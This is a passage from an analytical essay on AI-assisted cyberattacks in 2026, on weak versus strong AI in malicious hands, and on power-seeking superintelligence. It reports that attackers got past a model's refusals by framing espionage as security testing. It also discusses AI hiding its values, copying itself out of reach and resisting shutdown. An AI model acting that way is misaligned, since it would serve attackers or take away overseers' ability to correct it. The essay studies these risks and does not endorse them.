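The case is limited as evidence about weak AI. The attackers used general models, and the NCSC did not estimate how many ran a cheap open-weight model and how many bought access to a stronger one.

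### What an agent adds to an attack

The human attacker sets a goal, and the agent chooses each step based on the last result, often while attacking many organisations at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the work, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

The agent at PocketOS looked for another way when its credential did not match. The persistence that led to disaster there is useful to an intruder. The NCSC added that agents search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

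This is why attackers can rely on old flaws. When a software maker publishes a fix, the flaw becomes public, but attackers can still use it on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Many organisations leave such machines running for years, and often the machines were safe only because nobody had looked at them.

Suppose one organisation in 200 has a particular old flaw exposed to the internet. A person who can examine ten organisations a week has about a 5 per cent chance of finding one that week, while an agent that examines 1,000 will find about five. If each check takes $50 of somebody's time, finding one vulnerable organisation costs about $10,000. At $1 a check, it costs about $200. A small firm whose data would earn a criminal $2,000 is worth looking for only at the lower price.

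Attackers also have little reason to do anything harder. Adrian Sanabria, who writes for people who defend computer systems, argued in September that criminals avoid extra work unless forced to do it. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) had seen no increase in the use of previously unknown flaws and guessed that years-old ones were still "keeping attackers well fed". The NCSC had expected this in an earlier forecast, which judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security updates.

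For now, all this activity is noisy, so it is fairly easy to detect. People also noticed the Morris worm because it did too much. The NCSC warned that the makers of future frameworks might put more effort into stealth.

### The evidence of scale

The largest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data within a few days of discovering them. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published these counts of reports about unauthorised access:

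| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and more than nine times April's. The breaches affected about 260 million people over the whole period, roughly twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that this total counts many people more than once.

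AI's role in the Japanese surge is the least certain of the cases here. The commission's figures do not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but gives no source for this. The counts are also preliminary, and they cover reports rather than attacks. If somebody breaks into a contractor that handles a company's data, both the contractor and the company may report it. At September's rate there would have been about 160 reports in the first 16 days of October, so the excess is about 670. If one break-in at a large cloud supplier led 300 of its customers to report, it would account for nearly half of that excess. The timing fits the NCSC's account, and a rise this steep probably has a common cause, but the figures alone are not enough to identify it.

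The use of AI is much better established in the attack on the European Commission, the EU's executive, because the Commission confirmed it. It detected the attack on 22 October, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 19 November that "this was done with AI tools", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). This was the first time the EU had reported such an attack, according to an Associated Press story that Deccan Chronicle published as *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

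How much of the attack the AI carried out is unknown. Regnier did not name the tool, but Politico, citing an EU official, identified it as ARTEX, a free framework for security testing. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical refunds and translation for more than ten days. Some of that disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. Investigators had found no sign of a breach affecting staff in general and knew of no ransom demand, but they had not finished, and the Commission had notified some affected people.

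The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), covers far more attacks in much less detail. It describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The title is misleading because a Trump administration executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI was describing agents that run on existing models, under human direction.

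The FBI based its description on its own investigations and reports from victims, so there is little doubt that attackers used AI. It did not name any victims or give a count. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

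CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations in October and planted malicious software at nine of them, according to The Hacker News. A success rate of less than 5 per cent is good enough when each attempt costs almost nothing. Microsoft described another Chinese group whose agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations after a break-in at one supplier. In several cases the group went from first approach to privileged access in under three hours. In an earlier alert, reprinted as JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI also reported the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complicated attacks on many targets at once. The drug-design test could not support this part of the malicious-hands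 argument.

None of the agencies has shown how much of this is additional harm. If criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins every month, and the number in which they use AI rises from 50 to 400 over a few months, AI-assisted attacks have risen eightfold, though the number of victims may be the same. The NCSC's statement on 24 November was about AI-assisted attacks, so some of the rise could be attackers switching to AI. Such attacks also became easier to recognise once investigators knew what the popular frameworks looked like.

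An earlier statement can be reconciled with the NCSC's. On 3 November, when the agency launched its annual report, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The annual report, which includes the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), covers the year to 31 August, before the rise began. Attacks on old flaws can also multiply while attackers mostly ignore the new ones.

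The documented harm consists of stolen data, disrupted offices and intruders who may still be inside some networks. No agency has linked these attacks to a death or a long failure of essential services. The harm is serious and expensive, but much less severe than the disasters on Dvorsky's list.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The autumn attacks had a well-known forerunner, which Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got past the model's training to refuse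 such work by presenting it as legitimate security testing.

Outsiders mainly disputed how much of the work the AI had done and how new the attack was. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that victims and other companies normally use to check such a report. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much reliable work out of a model that frustrated ordinary users. Others noted that the agent had relied on common, freely available tools and that most of the attempts had failed. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or produced passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

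The figure of 80 to 90 per cent also depends on how one measures the work. If an agent sends thousands of requests and a person makes six decisions, the agent has done nearly all the work by volume, but the person has done the most important part if those decisions determined whom to attack and what to steal. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further than Anthropic, describing the campaign as conducted "almost entirely by AI". Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the United States to invest more in automated cyber operations, so it has a reason to describe them as highly capable.

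Several governments and companies have described attacks in 2026 in which agents carried out most steps of a break-in. These reports make Anthropic's account easier to believe, but they do not confirm its percentage.

Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could ban the accounts and warn the victims once it understood what was happening. Nobody can do this when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

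### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared them on an index of hacking-related tests. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

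Other estimates are similar or shorter. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model whose weights became public in November matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, a gap of about five months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that on 3 December the same Chinese model was only 93 days behind on general ability, while the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. These figures come from different tests, so the differences between them do not show that the gap is closing quickly.

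A company can restrict a dangerous ability in its own model by refusing requests, checking who its customers are or giving defenders access first. Another company can still release an open-weight model with the same ability half a year later. The restriction therefore only delays wider access to the ability, and the length of the delay depends on other companies.

Whether six or seven months is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of security flaw, and its maker lets defenders use it immediately. An organisation that repairs its systems in three months will finish before an open-weight model catches up in July or August, but one that needs a full year will be exposed for the last five or six months of that year. Hospitals and factories that depend on old equipment may take even longer. AISI makes the more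 hopeful point that the gap gives advance notice, because the next models available to everybody will be roughly as capable as today's closed ones.

Attackers also need a framework to go with the model, but getting one seems to add little delay. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this did little to stop its spread. The Hacker News reports that a search of web records up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number of attackers is smaller.

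The short lag also makes the autumn attacks weaker evidence about simple systems. An open-weight model of October 2026 was cheap and weaker than the best models of the day, but it was about as good at hacking as any model the public could use in the spring. The writers who warned about weak AI between 2013 and 2017 had much cruder programs in mind.

### Known flaws and good practice

The NCSC says in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. This includes installing security updates promptly, removing forgotten accounts and keeping unnecessary systems off the internet. If the agency is right, one could argue that AI is hardly the problem, since the attacks exploit negligence that organisations could have ended years ago.

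But the same flaws were there in the spring, and the NCSC did not see the rise until September. Cheap agents made it worthwhile to look for the neglected flaws that made the attacks possible. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made roughly this point when he said that organisations had "collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap". The bug argument and the malicious-hands argument overlap here more than in any other case, because the attackers depend on other people's uncorrected errors.

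The NCSC's statement is credible because its staff help victims and see how intruders got in. But it covers only attacks the agency "has seen", and clumsy attacks are easier to detect than quiet ones. If the agency learned of 90 per cent of clumsy attacks and 10 per cent of quiet ones, nine-tenths of its cases would be clumsy even if the two kinds were equally common. Good practice may work less well against the attacks the agency does not know about.

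Following good practice everywhere is also harder than it sounds. If an organisation has 500 systems connected to the internet, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a neglected flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. A human intruder who tries 20 systems has only about a 4 per cent chance of finding a flaw, whereas an agent that tries all 500 will find any that exist. If the organisation becomes ten times as careful, the chance of at least one flaw falls to about 10 per cent, but nearly 100 out of 1,000 equally careful organisations would still have one.

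Defenders also use AI. A British government project that used it to search official networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they own the systems and can change them. But David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, thinks attackers will gain more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A hospital cannot let an agent that fails 95 times in 100 make changes to its network, whereas an attacker can tolerate that failure rate.

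Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the flood of newly disclosed flaws in October partly as a sign that more people were working to repair the internet, although he expected the flood to take a long time to subside. But attackers can use each published repair to locate a flaw that hardly anybody knew about before, which puts anyone who has not installed the repair at risk.

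Sometimes users cannot install a repair in time, because the makers of some programs publish a correction to the code before the finished update reaches users. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes a controlled test in which Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 such corrections for a popular web browser. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Only the maker can close that gap, by sending out the update as soon as the correction becomes public.

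## Whether weaker or stronger AI does more harm in malicious hands

In the autumn of 2026, criminals did real damage with cheap AI models and old security flaws. A stronger model would presumably have made each criminal more dangerous, but far fewer people have access to the strongest models. To compare weaker and stronger models, we need to split expected harm into parts.

### Four factors

If people misuse a tool, the harm to expect from it in a year is roughly N × p × s × h:

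- N is the number of people with access to the tool.
- p is the share of them who try to do harm with it.
- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- h is the average damage per success.

Some invented figures show how a weak tool might compare with a strong one:

| Tool | N | p | s | Expected successes | h | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, widely available | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | $1 million | $50 million |
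| Strong, restricted | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 | $100 million | $50 million |
| Strong, widely available | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 500 | $100 million | $50 billion |

The restricted strong tool does more total harm than the weak one once a single success causes more than $100 million of damage. Below that, the weak tool does more harm because far more people have it. If everyone gets the strong tool, it does 1,000 times as much harm as the weak one. The weak tool therefore does more harm only while access to the strong one is restricted, and open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in about half a year.

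Misuse of the weak tool would harm about 50 people every year, while misuse of the restricted strong tool would harm no one in about 61 per cent of years. One or two years without victims would therefore be poor evidence that the strong tool is safe.

The share of people who try to do harm, p, probably differs between the two. A company can check who its customers are, which should lower p. But the few holders of a restricted model may include governments, and an intelligence agency is much more likely to attack somebody than a member of the public is. If 1 in 100 holders of the strong tool tries to do harm, it does more harm than the weak one once each success causes more than only $10 million in damage.

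*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar multiplication to estimate the harm from ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. It replaces N × p with the number of gangs and also multiplies by the number of attacks each gang makes. Ten gangs making 200 attacks a year each, with a 6.4 per cent success rate and $0.8 million of damage per success, cause about $102 million of damage a year. The study checks this estimate against what criminals earn. At about $165,000 in ransom per success, each ten-person gang would collect $2.1 million a year, which seems plausible. By these figures, victims lose nearly five times what the gangs collect.

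Cheap agents mainly increase the number of attacks. If each gang made 2,000 attacks a year and its success rate fell to 2 per cent, the damage would still rise to $320 million.

### What favours the weaker tools

Weaker tools have three advantages for an attacker: many people have them, nobody can withdraw them, and they don't refuse harmful requests. The program that designed toxic molecules had no way to refuse. Open-weight models can refuse, but users can remove their safeguards, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, did not refuse to take part in AISI's hacking tests.

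The NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want. But tools that make crimes quicker to plan may still raise the chance of an attempt a little, since some people who would not spend a month planning a crime might spend an afternoon on one.

Weaker tools are limited mainly in how much damage each successful attack can do. An attacker who relies on old flaws can only enter organisations that have not fixed them, and other organisations can protect themselves by installing an update that already exists.

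### What stronger models add

Stronger models can find weaknesses that nobody has repaired because nobody knew about them. The best test of this so far is Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking range (a simulated network for practising attacks). It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

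*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. AISI told them to take control of the research department's Windows machines and gave them no further help. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

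The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. In a real attack, 15 hours of experiments would give a security team time to notice something. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network.

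The simulated network was also small, with no real users, cloud services or leftover equipment. This could make it either easier or harder to attack than a real network, where old equipment and careless users often help intruders. AISI thought that a larger budget or a person guiding the model might improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in the most advanced models changes "the risk calculus for all organisations".

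Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category. In OpenAI's own tests, according to SecurityWeek, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws by itself.

An unknown flaw raises the damage per success because everyone who uses the product is exposed at once. If one organisation in 200 has left an old flaw unpatched, but one in five uses a product with a new flaw, the new flaw exposes 40 times as many organisations. None of them can install an update until the maker writes one.

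Cryptography is the extreme case, because most of the internet relies on the same few methods. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of these methods (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics, so organisations will have to replace the affected methods rather than patch software. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses.

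The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. American security agencies had said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But one of them, the National Security Agency, also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish their own methods, so outsiders can't judge how much damage an attacker could do. If a weakness lets people read encrypted messages, replacing the method will not protect messages that somebody has already copied.

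Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. No weaker tool is known to have done anything similar, so this is some of the best evidence that more capability can raise the possible damage as well as the success rate.

Stronger models can also replace scarce experts. The work on Zero Energy drew on cryptography, operating system internals and network protocol analysis, and few people know all three well. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* adds that large projects have until now needed many workers. This has held back destructive projects in particular, since most people will not join them and some will try to stop them. If AI does most of the work, a few people could carry out such a project.

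If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 12 per cent. If AI replaces all but two of them, that chance rises to 81 per cent. AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument does not show how large the effect is. Shortages of materials or laboratory space, for example, would still stop many plots that no longer needed accomplices.

### Whether a strong AI would refuse

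A sufficiently intelligent AI might refuse a malicious order, which would leave criminals with only weaker AI. It might refuse for two very different reasons.

A company can train a model to refuse harmful requests. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking in OpenAI's tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would still have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But a company can notice repeated attempts and close the account, so the protection is probably better than this calculation suggests.

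But whoever controls the model can also remove the refusal. AISI's tests of Zero Energy depended on this, since OpenAI's models attacked the network with their safeguards off. Trained refusal therefore protects well against ordinary customers but offers little protection against a dishonest maker, a government that can give the maker orders, or a thief who copies the model's files.

A system might instead refuse because of its own values, whoever gave the order. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) argue against counting on this, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. A malicious owner could buy a finished superintelligence and choose its goals ("just add your own goals"). The thesis concerns what is possible, not how often a strong AI would turn out to be kind, but a malicious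 owner would set the AI's goals rather than leave them to chance.

Even if a system had good values, its owner could try to change them. A dictator whose AI refuses to plan a massacre could tell engineers to retrain it. If the AI lets them, the next version obeys, and the refusal has delayed the massacre by perhaps a few weeks. If the AI hides its values from the engineers or copies itself to a computer they can't reach, it has escaped its operators' control.

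Most people would be glad if an AI prevented a dictator from changing its values. But an AI that can do this can also prevent well-meaning engineers from correcting its values, which might be wrong. This is the fear behind worries about loss of control. An AI could avoid the problem by refusing harmful requests while still accepting retraining and shutdown. That would protect against misuse by its users, but not by the people who control its training.

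### When people supply the planning

Arguments that people will lose control of AI usually depend on the AI doing its own planning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for instance, argues that AI threatens humanity's future when it combines three properties: it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion; it makes and carries out plans; and it understands what gaining power would allow it to do. A system with only the first property could still be dangerous, because people could supply the planning and the understanding of power.

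Unlike the paperclip-making superintelligence, a weaker AI might be superb at running paperclip factories but never think about power or who might stop it. A person who wants to rule the world could make the plans, guide the AI through difficult decisions, hide what it is doing and put many copies to work. Everyone else might permanently lose control of the future. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a much smaller real example. It had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning the attack.

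If machines become extremely capable before they become good at planning, this danger will arrive first, perhaps by years. There are several objections.

- **Autonomous AI would be worse in the long run.** It could act for years without guidance and coordinate in ways that human-directed systems can't. This may be true, but people would still have to survive the earlier danger.
- **The person and the machine together have all three properties.** On this view, the argument only redescribes Carlsmith's. But the division of labour makes a practical difference. Police can arrest a person or intercept orders, which they can't do when all the planning happens inside a machine.
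- **All powerful technology is dangerous in the wrong hands.** AI is unusual because one system can help with many kinds of harm, and copies cost almost nothing.
- **Research on controlling autonomous AI will solve this easier problem too.** It may come too late, and an AI that faithfully does what its owner wants is exactly what a malicious owner needs.
- **People could recover from one person's misuse.** They could not if that person gained permanent control or decided to kill everyone else.

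The reply to the last objection is the weakest because it depends on control lasting. Rulers die, and their helpers can betray them. One person can also direct only so many machines at once, which limits how much of the world a ruler could manage. Permanent control would probably require AI that could do much of the ruling by itself, and such AI would need the planning ability that the argument was supposed to work without.

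The assumption about timing also looks doubtful after Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra received a goal and worked out a 15-hour attack, so planning has developed alongside other abilities. People still choose the goals, and in that sense they still supply something the machines lack. In any case, the argument doesn't support the view that weaker tools are more dangerous. The hypothetical machine is far better than people at most of its work, so the argument shows that a strong AI could be catastrophic without disobeying anyone.

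### Narrow AI and deliberately malevolent AI

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to defending the view that weak AI could cause the worst outcomes. They consider only catastrophes that would kill everyone or end civilisation, and find several that narrow AI might cause. In one, a computer virus adapts itself to many kinds of hardware and tricks people into installing it. It could read someone's email and write a message in the same style, saying, for example, that a new draft of an article is attached.

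A virus would need to spread very widely through household gadgets to threaten civilisation, but it would need to infect only a few nuclear weapons control systems to do the same. This is consistent with the bug argument's premise that harm depends mainly on what a program controls.

Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine ransomware that uses some of the money it extorts to pay people to install it elsewhere and write improvements. The Morris worm could not improve because it could not write code. Paying programmers would let this ransomware improve without that ability, but only as fast as they worked, and any of them could report it.

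Turchin and Denkenberger don't think a virus that affected only one area, such as cars or power stations, would cause human extinction. That would take many viruses at once, or a single virus that could attack nearly every computer and was designed to do as much damage as possible. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies could prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities to later work, so their list shows what might happen but doesn't rank narrow AI against superintelligence. A virus that adapts to almost every machine would also be much less narrow than a program that designs molecules.

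Pistono and Yampolskiy think people who build a dangerous AI on purpose could be a much more serious problem than bugs or design mistakes, and one of their reasons is persuasive. The makers of a faulty system usually want to help repair it, but a malicious maker would build in defences against anyone who tried. Their list of possible malicious makers includes armies, companies, criminals, doomsday cults, and AI safety researchers who want to secure their funding. They do not estimate how many such people would try or succeed, so they give no values for p or s.

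Their advice on secrecy also shows how hard it is to reduce every factor at once. They argue that closed software lets a malicious group work unobserved, and that more people can find and fix problems in open software. But they admit that publishing an AI's code might let people with little skill turn a safe system into a malevolent one. Openness may therefore lower the chance that each attack succeeds while increasing the number of people who can attempt one.

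### Whether defenders gain as much

AI helps defenders too. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test version of its research platform for faulty settings, and found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Attackers can still use the same ability more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains the reasoning of the NCSC's David Chismon. An attacker's agent can tell when it has succeeded, because the break-in works or the malware sends back a signal, and automated systems do well when results are this clear. A defender often can't tell whether a change prevented anything, and a bad change can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

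Chismon's argument applies best to changes on live systems and less to finding flaws in software before release, when a failed attempt does no harm and a successful one protects every customer. Stronger models may help defenders most at this stage, provided software makers get them before attackers do.

The cryptographic discoveries gave defenders such a head start. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government, restricted access to their findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop similar attacks. Both companies now plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Most organisations have less money and expertise and will probably take longer. If an unrestricted model can find the same weaknesses before they finish, the early warning will have protected only the organisations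 that had already replaced their cryptography.

The balance is different again for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software. AI Impacts notes that AI should speed up work on countermeasures as well as on dangerous technologies, but a vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured. Turchin and Denkenberger think that humanity may need a powerful AI to monitor thousands of potential bioterrorists, and that delaying such a system would increase other risks. They also warn that worldwide surveillance could turn into a global dictatorship, so even a defensive AI could do enormous harm if the wrong people controlled it.

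## The evidence for superintelligence as the greater danger

In every case of misuse, a person chooses the harmful goal. The older fear about superintelligence is that well-meaning people would build a very capable machine, accidentally give it a slightly wrong goal, and discover that they could no longer change it.

### From capability to power-seeking

Joe Carlsmith's argument for this fear concerns machines that combine capability, planning and an understanding of power. A machine that lacks one of these is much less worrying. Deep Blue planned many chess moves ahead, but nothing in the program represented the plug in the wall, so it could not have planned to protect the plug. A chatbot that explains politics may understand power well but never act to gain any.

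In outline, the argument runs:

1. Companies have strong reasons to build machines with all three properties, because such machines can do more useful work.
2. A machine that plans favours steps that make success more likely.
3. Money, computing power, access to other systems and freedom from interruption make success more likely for almost any goal.
4. A machine with all three properties can work this out and act on it.
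5. If its goal differs from what people want, it therefore has a reason to gain power over them and to prevent them from correcting it.

Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and no chance if somebody switches it off. If there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will, its overall chance of success is 72 per cent. Preventing the switch-off would raise that to 90 per cent, whether the goal is to make paperclips or to cure malaria.

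The final step is the easiest to doubt, because a machine can have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to. Developers can train a machine to accept being switched off, and if the machine gives that rule enough weight, a gain of 18 percentage points will not outweigh it. But the training may not work in situations that nobody tested. Carlsmith's argument shows that a machine could be dangerous without hatred or fear of death, but not how likely this is.

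### Russell's replies to common dismissals

Many AI researchers have dismissed such worries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that perhaps their most common response is that people can always switch the machine off. He replied in 2019 that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that, and compared the idea to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by "just putting stones on the right squares".

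Russell's comparison with Go slightly understates people's advantages. Both players in Go have the same kinds of move, but a computer's owners control its electricity and can inspect its files. A machine would need to be far more capable than its owners, or already have a great deal of access, before these advantages stopped mattering. Russell's reply works well against the idea that an off switch guarantees safety, but less well for machines only slightly more capable than people.

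Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answered, with the same reasoning as Carlsmith, that nobody has to build it in because staying switched on helps achieve almost any objective. This applies mainly to machines that pursue an objective over a long time, since a program that answers one question and stops gains little from running longer.

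The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Bundy objected to Good's intelligence explosion on similar grounds. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, and that this has not protected them from us. A machine could likewise be worse than people at many things and still be better at the things that bring power.

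The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replied that it might understand this, but the problems would not count against its plan unless its goal included avoiding them. A chess program, for example, plays a move because it calculates that its opponent will lose the queen.

Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that the right time to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. Unlike the asteroid, superintelligence has no known date or measured course. Ng's comparison is also misleading, because companies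 are spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars.

Russell concluded that the sceptics had not explained why superintelligent machines would necessarily stay under human control. He is right, but "necessarily" is a high standard. His replies to the sceptics remove several reasons for thinking the probability of escape is zero, but they do not prove that such machines would escape.

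### Why resistance to repair matters

The faulty programs at Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare did nothing to prevent people from repairing them. One attempted repair at Knight made the losses worse, but staff could still try something else. The Morris worm kept sending out new copies, but it could not find new ways into computers once administrators had closed the old ones. A capable machine with the wrong goal might resist repair, because a repair would stop it from reaching that goal.

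The best reason for ranking a capable machine with a wrong goal as more dangerous than a bug is that people may get only one chance to fix it. Suppose each attempt at repair has a 50 per cent chance of working. People who can try ten times will fail only once in 1,024 cases, but equally skilled people who lose control of the machine after the first failure will fail half the time. Such a machine could be the greater danger even if it did no more damage per day than a bug, because the damage could continue indefinitely.

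### Bundy's forecast and the general models of 2026

In 2017 Bundy set aside the danger of superintelligence partly because he expected a "zoo" of specialised machines, with people directing them and handling unusual cases. He had lived through many cycles of excitement about AI, so he did not expect the latest one to be different.

An experiment in October 2026 tested that forecast fairly directly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave general models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65 per cent. In an earlier, smaller attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI failed all of the tasks.

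Bundy was therefore wrong to expect a zoo of separate narrow systems, since one model now does many kinds of office work. He was closer to right about the gaps in their abilities. A chart that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still need a person to redo it, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean that the models finished 65 per cent of the jobs. Narrow systems also still exist, such as Cloudflare's bot detector and the drug-design program. But the failed forecast removes one of Bundy's main reasons for calling superintelligence very remote.

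### AI that helps to build AI

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that are skilled at designing machines, so the ability to do AI research is the most important one to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives three measures for this: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

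Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely by itself. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of each one the AI had done.

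A company that uses its own product to rate that product could easily be too generous. The rise since February is more convincing than the figure itself, because a constant bias would affect both months. However, a rater could also become more generous over time.

The share is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the remaining 74 per cent, it would go about 2.7 times as fast.

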